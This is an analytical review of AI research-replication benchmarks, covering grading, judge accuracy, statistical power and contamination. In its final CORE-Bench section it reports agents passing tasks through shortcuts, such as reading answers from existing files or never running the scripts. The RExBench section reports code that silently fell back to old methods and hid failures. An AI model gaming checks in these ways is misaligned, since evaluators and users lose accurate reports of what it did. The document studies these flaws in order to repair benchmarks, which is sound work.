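The grader passes or fails each leaf. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, up to the root. The following rubric, invented for illustration, has seven leaves for a paper that compares a new model with an older method, the baseline.

| Branch (weight) | Leaves (weight and mark) | Branch score |
|---|---|---|
| Code (2) | New model coded (2, pass); training procedure coded (1, pass); baseline coded (1, fail) | 75% |
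| Execution (1) | New model trained (1, pass); baseline trained (1, fail) | 50% |
| Results (1) | New model beats baseline (1, fail); lead shrinks with more data (1, fail) | 0% |

The paper's score is (2 × 75 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 50 percent. If all three branches had equal weight, it would be 42 percent. Starace and colleagues set the weights by hand according to each requirement's importance to the paper, and they acknowledge that other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid.

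The final score is the plain average over the twenty papers. Since the rubrics have between 69 and 1,963 leaves, a leaf in the shortest counts on average 28 times as much as one in the longest. Averaging by paper is better than pooling all the leaves, which would give nearly a quarter of the weight to a single paper.

### The accuracy and cost of the judge

A language model judge grades each leaf using the paper, the requirement and the relevant parts of the submission. If the submission is too long, the judge first ranks the files and then receives only the top ten.

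To validate the judge, Starace and colleagues marked partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the judge's marks with their own. They measured agreement with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that are correct) and recall (the share of true passes that the judge finds). The table gives results for several models. The human cost assumes 12 hours of work at $100 an hour.

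| Judge | F1 | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|
| Random marks | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |
| Human expert | (the standard) | about $1,200 |

The team chose o3-mini as the judge. Grading three runs on each of twenty papers costs about $4,000 with o3-mini and would cost about $72,000 with human experts.

The chosen judge was also right on 83 percent of leaves. The effect of its errors on a paper's score depends on their pattern. Suppose a rubric has 400 equally weighted leaves. If wrong passes and wrong fails are equally common and independent of one another, they mostly cancel and leave a typical error of 1.9 points. But if the judge is wrong on 17 percent of both the satisfied and the unsatisfied leaves, a submission that satisfies 20 percent of the leaves will score about 30 percent, and one that satisfies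 90 percent will score about 76 percent. The gap between the two submissions will shrink by a third.

An F1 score cannot show which pattern applies, but the benchmark's first results rule out the worst case for weak submissions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 5 percent on the Code Development leaves, which would have been impossible if the judge had wrongly passed 17 percent of unsatisfied leaves. The results don't rule it out for strong submissions, where the judge has to notice a few subtle mistakes in mostly correct code. The judge was also less accurate on code, with an F1 of 0.72, than on execution (0.82) or results (0.94).

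### The results of April 2025

Starace and colleagues tested six models, all long superseded, with a simple scaffold called BasicAgent. Most of the models stopped early, so the team also built IterativeAgent, which prevents the model from ending its attempt and prompts it to work one step at a time. The table gives average scores in percent with the published standard errors.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
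|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 ± 0.8 | 16.1 ± 0.1 |
| o1 | 13.2 ± 0.3 | 24.4 ± 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 ± 0.3 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 ± 0.1 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2 ± 0.2 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 8.5 ± 0.8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main experiment, at 21 percent, but o1 overtook it with the other scaffold. Even a perfectly precise measurement with one scaffold would therefore not reliably show which model was better in general.

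The published error bars cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same twenty papers. An error estimate based on the paper-by-paper scores also accounts for the choice of papers. Claude's scores ranged from 5 to 41 percent across the papers, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. Dividing by the square root of 20 gives a standard error of 2.0 points, two and a half times the published figure. The same calculation for o1 gives 1.7 points, compared with a published 0.3.

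Claude's lead over o1 with BasicAgent remains after this correction. The lead averages 6.6 points on the paper-by-paper scores, which put Claude slightly below its headline figure. The standard error of the paired difference is 2.0 points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 2.5 to 10.7 points. Claude scored higher on 15 of the 20 papers.

The human comparison is much smaller. Eight people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning made three attempts at each of four papers, working part-time with AI assistants allowed. After one week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. One of these ended after 24 hours, so the main comparison covers three papers. The best human attempts at those papers averaged 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work. On the same papers, o1 scored 26.6 percent. It led in the early hours, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and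 the humans were ahead after 24 hours.

This comparison favors the humans because it compares the best of three people with the average of three o1 runs. The human score has no error bar, and with only three papers, one unusual paper could change the result considerably. The comparison supports the modest conclusion that capable people with two days of working time could do better than o1 on these papers.

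### Scores since then

By August 2026 the best reported scores had passed 90 percent, but on an easier version of the test. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reported 93.0 percent for Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.8. The team's results table labels these scores "PaperBench", but according to a note below it, they come from PaperBench Code-Dev, which drops the re-execution step and grades only the Code Development leaves.

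Starace and colleagues released Code-Dev, a cheaper alternative to PaperBench that needs no GPU and costs about $10 per submission to grade. In 2025, o1 scored 43.4 percent on it. The rise to the 93 percent Qwen reported is far too large to be sampling error, although part of it could come from a change of judge, since Qwen used Claude Opus 4.6 for grading.

A high Code-Dev score is weak evidence of full replication. Across o1's attempts, Code-Dev and full scores had a correlation of only 0.48, so one explained less than a quarter of the variation in the other. The line Starace and colleagues fitted to those attempts predicts a full score of about 47 percent for an agent that scores 93 percent on Code-Dev. This extrapolates from a much weaker model, and newer agents may be far better at getting their code to run, which Code-Dev doesn't measure.

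Code-Dev also can no longer rank the leading models with confidence. If the differences between two agents vary from paper to paper as much as they did in 2025, the standard error of a gap on twenty papers is about 2 points, so Qwen3.8-Max's 2.5-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be luck. Code-Dev is close to saturation. The top score is seven points below the maximum, and some of that shortfall may reflect mistakes by the judge. Starace and colleagues did not expect even the original authors' code to get full marks on PaperBench, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs.

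Other users have reduced the benchmark in different ways. In December 2025, OpenAI used only the ten papers that need less than 10 gigabytes of external data, and turned off web browsing. GPT-5.2 scored one point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. With ten papers and the variation seen earlier in 2025, the standard error of such a gap is nearly 3 points, so the result is no evidence that either model is better. A week later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had the highest score of any OpenAI model on the same ten papers. OpenAI used these scores and three other evaluations to conclude that its models did not match a capable mid-career research engineer. *What Makes AI Research Replicable* (2025) used a "lite" subset of Code-Dev and stopped each agent after one hour, citing the early plateau in the original experiments. That plateau reflected the agents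 of 2025, and a one-hour limit could hide what a more persistent agent can do.

Contamination is another reason to be cautious about recent scores. The rubrics are public, and so is the code for almost all of the twenty papers. Starace and colleagues thought the papers too recent to have affected the models they tested, but warned that later models might have absorbed solutions in training. Banning agents from opening the authors' code during a run cannot prevent that earlier exposure. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reduces the risk by using 100 papers from a 2025 conference, about a third of which had no released code to memorise. Its selection process is also designed so that the benchmark can be rebuilt from new papers every year.

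### Whether the requirements count as a sample

Starace and colleagues concede that twenty papers is a small sample and that PaperBench would ideally cover more machine-learning research. They defend the number by pointing to the thousands of requirements in the rubrics.

The small rubric above shows why those requirements are not independent. All four of its failures occurred because the agent never coded the baseline. Later leaves in the real rubrics also often depend on earlier ones, since an agent cannot match a result from an experiment it never ran.

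The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, measures the loss. PaperBench has an average of 416 leaves per paper (m). If any two leaves from the same paper have a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 415 × 0.2, or 84, and the effective sample size is 8,316/84, or about 99. Doubling the length of every rubric would add less than one to the effective sample size, because the limit for twenty papers is 20/0.2, or 100. Ten more papers with similar rubrics would add about 50.

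The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and the published scores suggest it was too high for the agents of 2025. Claude's average had a standard error of 2.0 points, including the uncertainty from the choice of papers. About 400 independent pass-or-fail items, a twentieth of 8,316, would give the same precision at Claude's success rate. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.05. The correlation may be higher for stronger agents. The 2025 agents failed nearly all the Execution and Result Match leaves on every paper, which limited how much the papers could differ. If an agent gets its code running on some papers but not others, hundreds of leaves will pass or fail together.

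More papers with fewer checks each can therefore be a better use of effort. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which tests the replication of social and behavioural science claims, has 3,128 checkpoints in 39 tasks. With the same assumed correlation of 0.2, those checkpoints are equivalent to about 186 independent ones, nearly twice as many as PaperBench's 8,316 leaves. RECLAIM tests one result from each of 100 papers, and on that assumption those results would provide about as much information as all of PaperBench's leaves.

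The published error bars are appropriate for benchmark accuracy, which concerns only these twenty papers. Estimating generalized accuracy requires treating the papers as the sample. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) does this when comparing a baseline with a new format for presenting research to agents. The experiment had 150 subtasks from 15 papers, and its main significance test used the 15 paper scores, giving a p-value of 0.028. The new format won on eight papers, lost on two and tied on five. The study also reports a p-value of 0.039 for this count alone, but the usual two-sided test gives 0.11. The evidence might have looked overwhelming if the 150 subtasks had been treated as the sample, but it is much weaker with only 15 papers.

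### What fine grading adds

Partial credit made it possible to distinguish between the agents of 2025. None of them fully replicated a paper, so a pass-or-fail test would have given them all zero out of twenty. With partial credit, the standard error of the gap between Claude and o1 was 2.0 points, so a test of twenty papers could detect a real difference of about 5.5 points with 80 percent power. With twenty pass-or-fail tasks, the difference would have to be about 31 points under the usual assumptions. Partial credit is a real improvement, although the two scales are not equivalent, since few scores in 2025 exceeded 45 percent even on a single paper.

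The types of leaf also show where the work breaks down. These are the average scores by type, in percent:

| | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (BasicAgent) | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1 (IterativeAgent) | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

The agents could write plausible code but rarely got it to run from start to finish, and they almost never reproduced the paper's results. A developer could reasonably conclude that testing and running the code needed more attention than writing it. The humans had the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Their score of 41 percent came mostly from code, and they matched fewer than one result in ten.

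A partial score can therefore be far higher than the rate of successful replication. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best agent earned 59 percent in partial credit but fully reproduced only 14 percent of the tasks. In RECLAIM, partial credit separated the agents better than full success did. For papers released with code and data but no trained model, the four agents achieved at least a partial result on 27 to 70 percent of papers but reproduced the chosen number on only 15 to 27 percent. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent's replications needs the rate of full success, while a developer tracking progress may learn more from partial credit.

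PaperBench was limited to twenty papers by the expense of expert rubrics, which better models may have reduced. Starace and colleagues found that models such as o1 could not write reliable rubrics. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write them for 310 tasks, each of which asks an agent to reproduce one figure from a paper. The tasks come from 100 papers, five times as many as in PaperBench. They sampled the judge several times for each attempt to reduce random error. To check its marks, they collected 117 rankings of attempts from 20 researchers, and found that the marks agreed with human assessment. A model-written rubric may still miss a requirement that the paper never mentions but its author would know to include.

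## ResearchCodeBench and RExBench, two small suites scored by running code

Testers score ResearchCodeBench and RExBench by running the submitted code and checking its output, whereas PaperBench relies on a language model to judge thousands of requirements. In ResearchCodeBench, a model fills in missing parts of the code from recent machine-learning papers, while in RExBench, an agent carries out a new experiment that builds on a published one. ResearchCodeBench has 212 problems and RExBench has 12, but the difference in scores needed to tell two agents apart may be similar on both.

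### How twenty papers became 212 challenges

*ResearchCodeBench* (Hua et al., 2025) takes 20 machine-learning papers from 2024 and 2025 and removes pieces of their published code that implement each paper's new idea. The model receives the whole paper and the surrounding code in one prompt. It has to supply the missing piece in a single reply without running the code, so the original version tests a model rather than an agent.

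The missing pieces total 1,449 lines, according to *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, or about seven lines each. The team split some papers into many small challenges. Harbor's *researchcodebench* page lists nine from a paper on a neural-network component called DyT, including separate challenges for the component's bias, its weight, and the step that passes data through it.

Experts wrote the tests, using each paper's own code as the reference for correct behaviour. Such tests can be too strict. While converting the benchmark to run on its platform, the Harbor team found that one paper's code gave slightly different results from run to run. The team relaxed the permitted numerical difference for that paper from one ten-millionth to one thousandth. Under the original limit, correct code could have failed by chance.

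Each solved challenge counts in proportion to its lines of code. A model that solves a two-line and a three-line challenge but fails a 15-line one scores 5/20, or 25 percent, although it solved two of the three. The weighting prevents trivial challenges from dominating the score but makes the score depend more on a few long ones.

### Scores in 2025 and since

Hua and colleagues tested 32 models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 37.3 percent, according to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026). On a harder subset, the best model scored 33 percent. The models struggled mainly to write code that carried out the algorithm the paper described, and had little trouble with Python syntax.

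The team also ran the test without the paper in the prompt. Including the paper raised the strongest models' scores by up to 30 points, but it barely changed small models' scores or lowered them. This is evidence that the test is valid, because a model that only recalled the code or guessed something plausible would not need the paper.

Hua and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing the date of each paper's code with the models' training cutoffs. For 13 of the 20 papers, the code first appeared after the latest cutoff, January 2025. Every model scored lower on those 13 papers than on all 20. Because the 20 include the 13, the gap between the 13 and the other seven must be larger than that difference.

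Memorised code would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in difficulty between the papers, and seven older papers are too few to rule that out. Testing a model whose training ended before December 2023 could help separate the two explanations, because none of the code existed by then and memory could not explain a drop in that model's score.

The 2025 scores are now a poor guide to what AI can do. The Harbor team ran eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on all 212 challenges, in a version that lets an agent run code and revise it. Each model ran three times in each of two scaffolds, for a total of 48 attempts per challenge. On 191 challenges, the 16 combinations of model and scaffold did not all get the same score, so at least one run must have solved each of these. The newer agents together therefore solved at least 90 percent of the challenges, whereas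 many challenges went unsolved by every model family in 2025. A single agent's score would be lower, because this figure pools all 48 attempts.

### How many independent challenges there are

Challenges from the same paper are related, so the design effect applies. If any two challenges from the same paper have a correlation of 0.2, and every paper contributes the same number of challenges, the 212 challenges provide as much information as 73 independent ones.

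The papers do not contribute equally, however. Harbor lists 37 challenges from a single paper, EoMT, and only five from another. For groups of unequal size, the formula becomes

effective sample size = N² / (N(1 − ρ) + ρ × Σm²)

where N is the total number of challenges, ρ is the correlation and Σm² is the sum of the squared group sizes. Large groups increase that sum sharply, and EoMT alone adds 1,369 to it. With the group sizes in Harbor's list, the effective sample size is at most about 57. The smallest difference the suite can detect in a paired comparison, 10 points for 212 independent problems, then rises to about 19.

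The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, but anyone can now measure it using the results of 31 models on every challenge, which are on Stanford AIMS Lab's *ResearchCodeBench* page. The Harbor team's analysis suggests that the challenges overlap heavily. A single underlying factor explained 78 percent of the variation in its agents' results on ResearchCodeBench, compared with an average of about 50 percent within other benchmarks. The 78 percent figure is probably due in part to the wide range of ability among the eight models, since a strong model beats a weak one on almost every challenge.

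In the same analysis, the Harbor team predicted agents' scores on each of 54 benchmarks from their scores on the others. ResearchCodeBench was the hardest to predict, with a typical error of 22 points, compared with about 6 points overall. The suite therefore seems to measure something the other benchmarks miss, although it has far fewer than 212 independent problems.

### One RExBench task from instruction to verdict

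Edwards and colleagues based RExBench on 12 studies, mostly about language processing. They chose studies in their own areas of expertise whose released code they could rerun. Another author checked each expert's reference solution, which had to finish within 12 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). The team also avoided extensions that depend on commercial models, because nobody could reproduce the result if a company withdrew the model.

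WinoDict, one of the 12 studies, tested whether a language model can use a word it has just learned. It took puzzles that require working out what a pronoun refers to, replaced a key word with an invented one, and defined the invented word. In the extension, the replacement is an ordinary English word, so the model has to ignore the meaning it already knows. The hypothesis is that this is harder and that the difficulty may depend on how common the word is.

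The agent must build three sets of puzzles. One takes its replacement words from the most common fifth of a frequency list, one from the least common fifth, and one from the whole list, with wider bands for adjectives. Each replacement must have the same part of speech and grammatical form as the original, so only a past-tense verb can replace a past-tense verb. The agent must also write code that tests the language model Gemma 2 9B on each set and saves three files of results. One script must do all of this, and the agent should leave the rest of the original code unchanged.

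The agent submits a patch, a file listing its edits. The testers apply the patch to a clean copy of the original code and run the script on the same kind of hardware they used for the reference solution. The script may take up to 12 hours, while the reference solution takes about 30 minutes. The run succeeds if its results are close enough to the reference solution's. With Claude Sonnet 4, the best agent in the main experiment produced code that ran without errors in all five attempts, but only three gave the right results.

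### How wide the target range should be

If a task always gives the same output, the agent's numbers must match the reference exactly. Otherwise, Edwards and colleagues run the reference solution five times with different random seeds and accept any result within two standard deviations of the average. Suppose the five runs give accuracies of 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64 percent. The average is 62 percent and the standard deviation is 1.6 points, so the agent's result passes if it is between about 59 and 65 percent.

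The team estimates the average and standard deviation from only five runs. Assuming a bell curve, a range of two standard deviations around that average therefore covers about 86 percent of correct results, so one correct implementation in seven would fail. The range would cover about 95 percent if the team knew the true average and standard deviation. With five runs, covering 95 percent would take three standard deviations. The risk of failing a correct implementation is greater when a task produces several numbers that must all fall within their ranges.

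In practice, fewer than one in seven correct runs seem to have been rejected. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 passed 36 of their 120 runs with the better scaffold. A one-in-seven rejection rate would mean that about six more of their runs were correct, but Edwards and colleagues reviewed these agents' failures by hand and reported no such cases. This may be because some tasks give the same output every time and the team fixed the random seeds wherever it could. CORE-Bench also derives target ranges from repeated runs, and some of its ranges have rejected correct answers.

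### Results with and without hints

The main experiment combined six models with two scaffolds, making twelve agents. With aider, the model names the files to change and then makes all the edits at once. OpenHands lets the model search, read and edit files over up to 250 steps. The team later added Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over five runs of each task. The last two columns give the rates after adding the hints about where to look and then the step-by-step guidance.

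| Model | aider | OpenHands | OpenHands, first hints | OpenHands, both hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (added later) | 23 | 42 | 62 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 33 | 43 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 27 | 37 | 43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 27 | 40 | 35 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 8 | 22 | 13 |
| o1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Neither scaffold let the agents run Python, so they had to write experiments without testing them. Researchers and current coding agents rarely work that way. The scores therefore probably understate what even these models could have done.

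One task can change an average a lot. Opus 4.5 solved a task called Entity Tracking in all five runs with the first level of hints, but in none with both levels. That task accounts for 8 of the 12 points Opus 4.5 lost when the second level was added. Its published results also contain an impossible entry, a 60 percent success rate without hints on a task where none of its code ran. If the true rate on that task was zero, the model's overall score without hints was 37 percent rather than 42.

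The hints were partly meant to show that agents could solve the tasks at all, but two of the twelve remained unsolved at every hint level. These tasks were based on the studies VariErr-NLI and *Reasoning or Reciting*, and agents attempted each one 210 times. With both levels of hints, the OpenHands agents using Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 produced working code for *Reasoning or Reciting* in every run but never got the right numbers.

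The target range for that task may be too narrow, or the agents may have missed something. They edited only two-fifths of the files that the expert changed, which suggests but does not prove that they missed something. An independent expert could settle the question by doing the task from the written instruction alone.

### What reading the failures revealed

Some failures are obvious because the program crashes. In others, the code runs but produces plausible, wrong numbers. Edwards and colleagues counted 6 of these silent errors by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 24 by Claude Sonnet 4, both with OpenHands, and concluded that such errors become more common as models improve.

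Their task-by-task results show a smaller increase, from 11 runs to 21, and even the much weaker o1 had 20. The trend is clearer in silent errors' share of failed runs, which was 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 33 percent for o1, 48 percent for GPT-5 and 53 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Better models avoid more crashes, so a larger share of their remaining mistakes is hard to notice.

In one task, an agent had to measure the complexity of some programs with a software library. It used the library incorrectly, and its code substituted zero whenever it found no value. The experiment ran to the end and reproduced the original paper's results, as if the agent had changed nothing. In another task, two agents misused a library, but their code was written to fall back on the old method if an error occurred. A researcher without a reference solution could have taken either result as a real finding.

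About two-thirds of the silent errors were mistakes in logic, and the rest were wrong values, such as an incorrect setting or file path. The team judged 16 easy to fix, 4 of medium difficulty and 4 hard. Many of the harder ones arose because the agent made changes nobody had asked for. Even the experts who wrote the reference solutions could not always trace the cause. Based on these failures, the team recommended letting agents test small pieces of code and undo faulty steps, which it could not have concluded from a success rate alone.

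Twelve tasks provide much weaker evidence about why some tasks are harder than others. Edwards and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results and found that agents did worse when the reference solution changed more lines of code, an effect significant at the 1 percent level. The model controlled for the number of files in the original code, the code's popularity and the paper's citations, but not for other differences between tasks. Since each task has only one line count, the analysis effectively compares twelve cases, and the reported significance is probably overstated.

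### Whether twelve tasks can separate agents

Edwards and colleagues concede that RExBench may not separate very similar models, but they argue that it already shows clear differences between scaffolds and between models. They also write that it tracks progress as new models appear, for example from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4.

The published error bars are too narrow to test these claims because they are based on the standard error over all of an agent's runs. For Claude Sonnet 4, treating the 60 runs as independent gives a standard error of 6 points. Calculating it from the twelve task averages, which also accounts for the choice of tasks, gives 11 points.

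The next table compares agents task by task. With twelve tasks, a gap has to exceed about 2.2 standard errors to be significant at the 5 percent level.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 over o1 (OpenHands) | 33.3 | 11.4 | Yes |
| OpenHands over aider, averaged over the six original models | 11.4 | 5.1 | Barely |
| Claude Opus 4.5 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet (OpenHands) | 15.0 | 9.6 | No |
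| Claude Opus 4.5 over Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenHands) | 8.3 | 5.8 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet (OpenHands) | 6.7 | 7.1 | No |

RExBench can separate a capable model from one that solves nothing, and it gives some evidence that OpenHands is better than aider. It presents Claude Sonnet 4's improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example of progress, but the newer model succeeded in 20 of 60 runs and the older one in 16, a gap that random variation between runs could produce even on these same twelve tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 is probably better, but RExBench adds little evidence of that.

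The concession is therefore correct but understates the problem. With the variation seen here, a difference between two strong agents must be at least 16 to 20 points for RExBench to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Detecting a real difference of 8.3 points, the gap between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4, would take about 45 tasks. Detecting a difference of 6.7 points, the gap between Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7, would take more than 100. Four of the existing tasks also did not help rank the original twelve agents, because none of the agents solved them without hints.

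### Novelty and private answers as protection

ResearchCodeBench uses recent papers to limit contamination. That protection expires because the code is public and newer models may have trained on it. Hua and colleagues propose automating challenge creation so that new papers can be added to the benchmark as they appear.

RExBench relies on unpublished solutions. Edwards and colleagues keep them privately on Bitbucket rather than GitHub because developers have trained models on GitHub data. Other teams submit patches, which Edwards and colleagues run on their own machines, so agents never see the answers or the scoring code.

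Two of the tasks, COGS and Othello, are less new than the others because the ideas for their extensions came from other published papers, although no solution built on the original code was publicly available. Claude Sonnet 4 solved these two in every run but succeeded in only 20 percent of runs on the other ten. Prior knowledge of the ideas could have helped, but both extensions also need relatively simple changes. COGS, for example, mainly involves training a model without stopping early.

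These are also the two tasks on Harbor's *rexbench/rexbench* page, where one of the original authors has made them available for anyone to run. Wider access makes the suite easier to use but increases the risk that tasks or answers will enter training data. Secrecy, however, makes faults harder to find. The Harbor team could find and fix the overly strict test in ResearchCodeBench because the tests were public, but outsiders cannot inspect RExBench's reference solutions for similar faults.

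### Independence, realism and cost

| | ResearchCodeBench | RExBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal size | 212 challenges from 20 papers | 12 tasks from 12 studies |
| Effective sample size | At most about 57, if the correlation is 0.2 | About 12 |
| Work required | Fill a gap of about seven lines | Program and run a new experiment |
| Protection against contamination | Recent papers | Unpublished extensions, private solutions |
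| Model fees per attempt | One reply | $0.02 to $5.21 on average, depending on the agent |

RExBench is closer to real research, since the agent must navigate a whole codebase and plan its own changes. Its tasks are still modest, and Edwards and colleagues say that most need no major rewriting and would not be extremely hard for an expert with a PhD. ResearchCodeBench tests only the step of turning a described method into code, so a failure is easier to interpret but is weaker evidence about how a model would handle a whole project.

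Both suites cost little to run compared with PaperBench, where one attempt and its grading cost about $466. ResearchCodeBench, in its original form, needs only one short reply per challenge. Five runs of every RExBench task cost about $310 in model fees with Claude Sonnet 4 and about $80 with Opus 4.5, which used fewer steps. The experiments add computing costs. Running all twelve reference solutions once takes about 24 hours, mostly on GPUs, so five full sets of working submissions would take about 120 hours. The main obstacle to expanding RExBench to 45 or 100 tasks is therefore the expert time needed to write and check each extension.

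## Repeated checks of the 45 tasks in CORE-Bench

Anyone can examine CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun the code of published studies, whereas the solutions behind RExBench are private. CORE-Bench's creators and others have rechecked its 45 test tasks several times since 2024 and found faults in 31 of them, although people had run every paper's code three times before the benchmark's release.

### The benchmark of 2024

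Siegel and colleagues started with all 5,090 capsules, or packages of code and data, then on CodeOcean. They kept 90 that met ten criteria, such as having code in Python or R and clearly labeled output. They set aside half of the 90 for developing agents and half for testing them. For each capsule, they wrote one or more questions about the output, such as what accuracy a model reached or what label an axis had. An agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly.

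The questions are the same at three levels of difficulty, but the agent gets less help at each level:

- Easy: the output of a successful run, so the agent only has to find the answers.
- Medium: a file that rebuilds the right software environment, with instructions for using it.
- Hard: only the code, the data and a README file, so the agent has to install the software and work out what to run.

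The benchmark is narrower because it uses only capsules known to work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls this selection bias a major limitation. Siegel and colleagues saw no need to include irreproducible papers because they were testing whether an agent can run the code, not whether the paper is right. A high score is therefore no evidence that an agent would notice when a paper's results fail to reproduce.

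To set the accepted range for a numerical answer, the team ran each capsule three times and calculated a 95 percent prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of one further run 95 percent of the time. If n runs have a mean of x̄ and a standard deviation of s, the interval is

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where t allows for the uncertainty in s. For three runs t is 4.30, so the interval extends about five standard deviations either side of the mean. If the runs give 80, 81 and 82 percent, any answer between about 76 and 86 percent passes. That is far more generous than RExBench's two standard deviations. But only 17 of the 181 questions had answers that varied between runs.

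The best agent of 2024 combined the model GPT-4o with CORE-Agent, a scaffold that the team adapted from the general-purpose AutoGPT in a few days. It solved 60 percent of the Easy tasks, 58 percent of the Medium ones and 21 percent of the Hard ones. AutoGPT with the same model solved 7 percent of the Hard tasks. On Hard tasks, agents often tried to install the same software library repeatedly until they reached the $4 limit per task. All the scores below are for the Hard level or its successors.

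### From 42 to 95 percent in December 2025

In late November 2025, the CORE-Bench team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42 percent with CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, and it scored 78 percent. Carlini also noticed that the grader had rejected some correct answers. The team then checked the model's answers by hand, marked eight affected tasks as correct, and removed a ninth, whose code needs a dataset from a web address that no longer works (Kapoor, 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*). The score rose to 95 percent, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

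The percentages correspond to 35 of 45 tasks before the repairs and 42 of 44 after them. Passes rose by seven rather than eight, so either one of the eight answers or the removed task must already have counted as a pass. In both cases, the benchmark caused eight of the ten recorded failures and the agent caused the other two.

Some of the faults came from the prediction intervals, which are wider when results vary more between runs. When three runs give exactly the same number, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. The grader then marks a correct run on another computer wrong if rounding changes the last decimal place. Other tasks had vague questions, and the grader accepted only one of several reasonable readings.

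These faults were hard to notice when agents were weak. The best agent of 2024 failed about 35 of the 45 tasks, mostly before it had any answer to submit. If it solved the eight faulty tasks about as often as the others, only one or two of its failures were correct answers marked wrong, and a reader would have had to go through about twenty logs to find one. By December 2025, grading faults caused four in five failures. Kapoor adds that strong agents often used correct methods that the builders had not anticipated.

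Shortcuts were found somewhat earlier. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, published in October 2025 by the group that runs CORE-Bench's leaderboard, describes searches of agents' logs on three benchmarks, including CORE-Bench, and reports that agents often exploited shortcuts. The best CORE-Bench score was then only about 51 percent. Some faults can therefore be found as soon as someone looks for them, but others appear only when an agent is good enough to reach the last step.

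The repairs raised the score by almost 18 points, whereas the standard error of a score near 95 percent on 44 tasks is about 3 points. For the strongest agent, bias was therefore a much bigger problem than sampling error on this small, hand-checked suite. It mattered less for weak agents. A grader that rejects correct answers on a sixth of the tasks lowers the score by about 16 points for an agent that solves 95 percent of them, but by only about 3 points for one that solves 20 percent. Since the faults lowered the scores of stronger agents more, they made progress look slower than it was.

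### Searching the logs for faults

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, went on to examine every task. They used Docent, an online tool in which a language model searches agents' logs for behaviour that the user describes. What they looked for depended on the grade:

- If the grader had failed a run, had the agent in fact solved the task and given a defensible answer?
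- If the grader had passed it, had the agent skipped the reproduction or the final calculation?
- In either case, could the agent have read the answer in a file that existed before it ran anything, or found it with a trivial count?

People then read the logs of all the failed tasks and all the tasks Docent had flagged. When an agent had done everything right and still failed, the team corrected the question, the answer key or the grader. When an agent had passed by guessing or by copying an existing result, they removed the task or the affected question. They left a task alone if the agent had run only the part of the code it needed and calculated the answer properly.

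| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rejected correct answers | 7 | The same accuracy appears unrounded in a text file and rounded in a figure |
| Task unsolvable or result not repeatable | 4 | The code downloads data from a dead web address |
| Question wrong or unclear | 3 | The question does not identify the test dataset |
| Answer key wrong | 1 | The key gives the lowest value on an axis instead of the highest |
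| Answer available without reproducing the study | 20 | The agent can count rows in a file that comes with the code |

Fifteen of the 45 tasks had errors and 20 had shortcuts. Four had both, so 31 tasks, or 69 percent, had at least one of these problems. Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 of the 31 and edited the other 15. They added ten new tasks, chosen from 27 candidates, to make a 39-task suite called CORE-Bench v1.1. Its grader allows for rounding and small numerical differences, and accepts more than one answer where a paper's own output contains several.

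Siegel and colleagues tried to prevent guessing by giving each task at least one question with an open-ended answer, but this doesn't help if the answer is already in the files. In one task, the agent has to run three scripts and report the labels of an orange line and a blue line in the final plot. Both labels are in the plotting script, and the plotting software assigns its default colours in a fixed order, so an agent can work out the answer without running the scripts. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) tested the Easy and Medium levels and flagged the same task, describing a run in which GPT-5.4 never executed the scripts.

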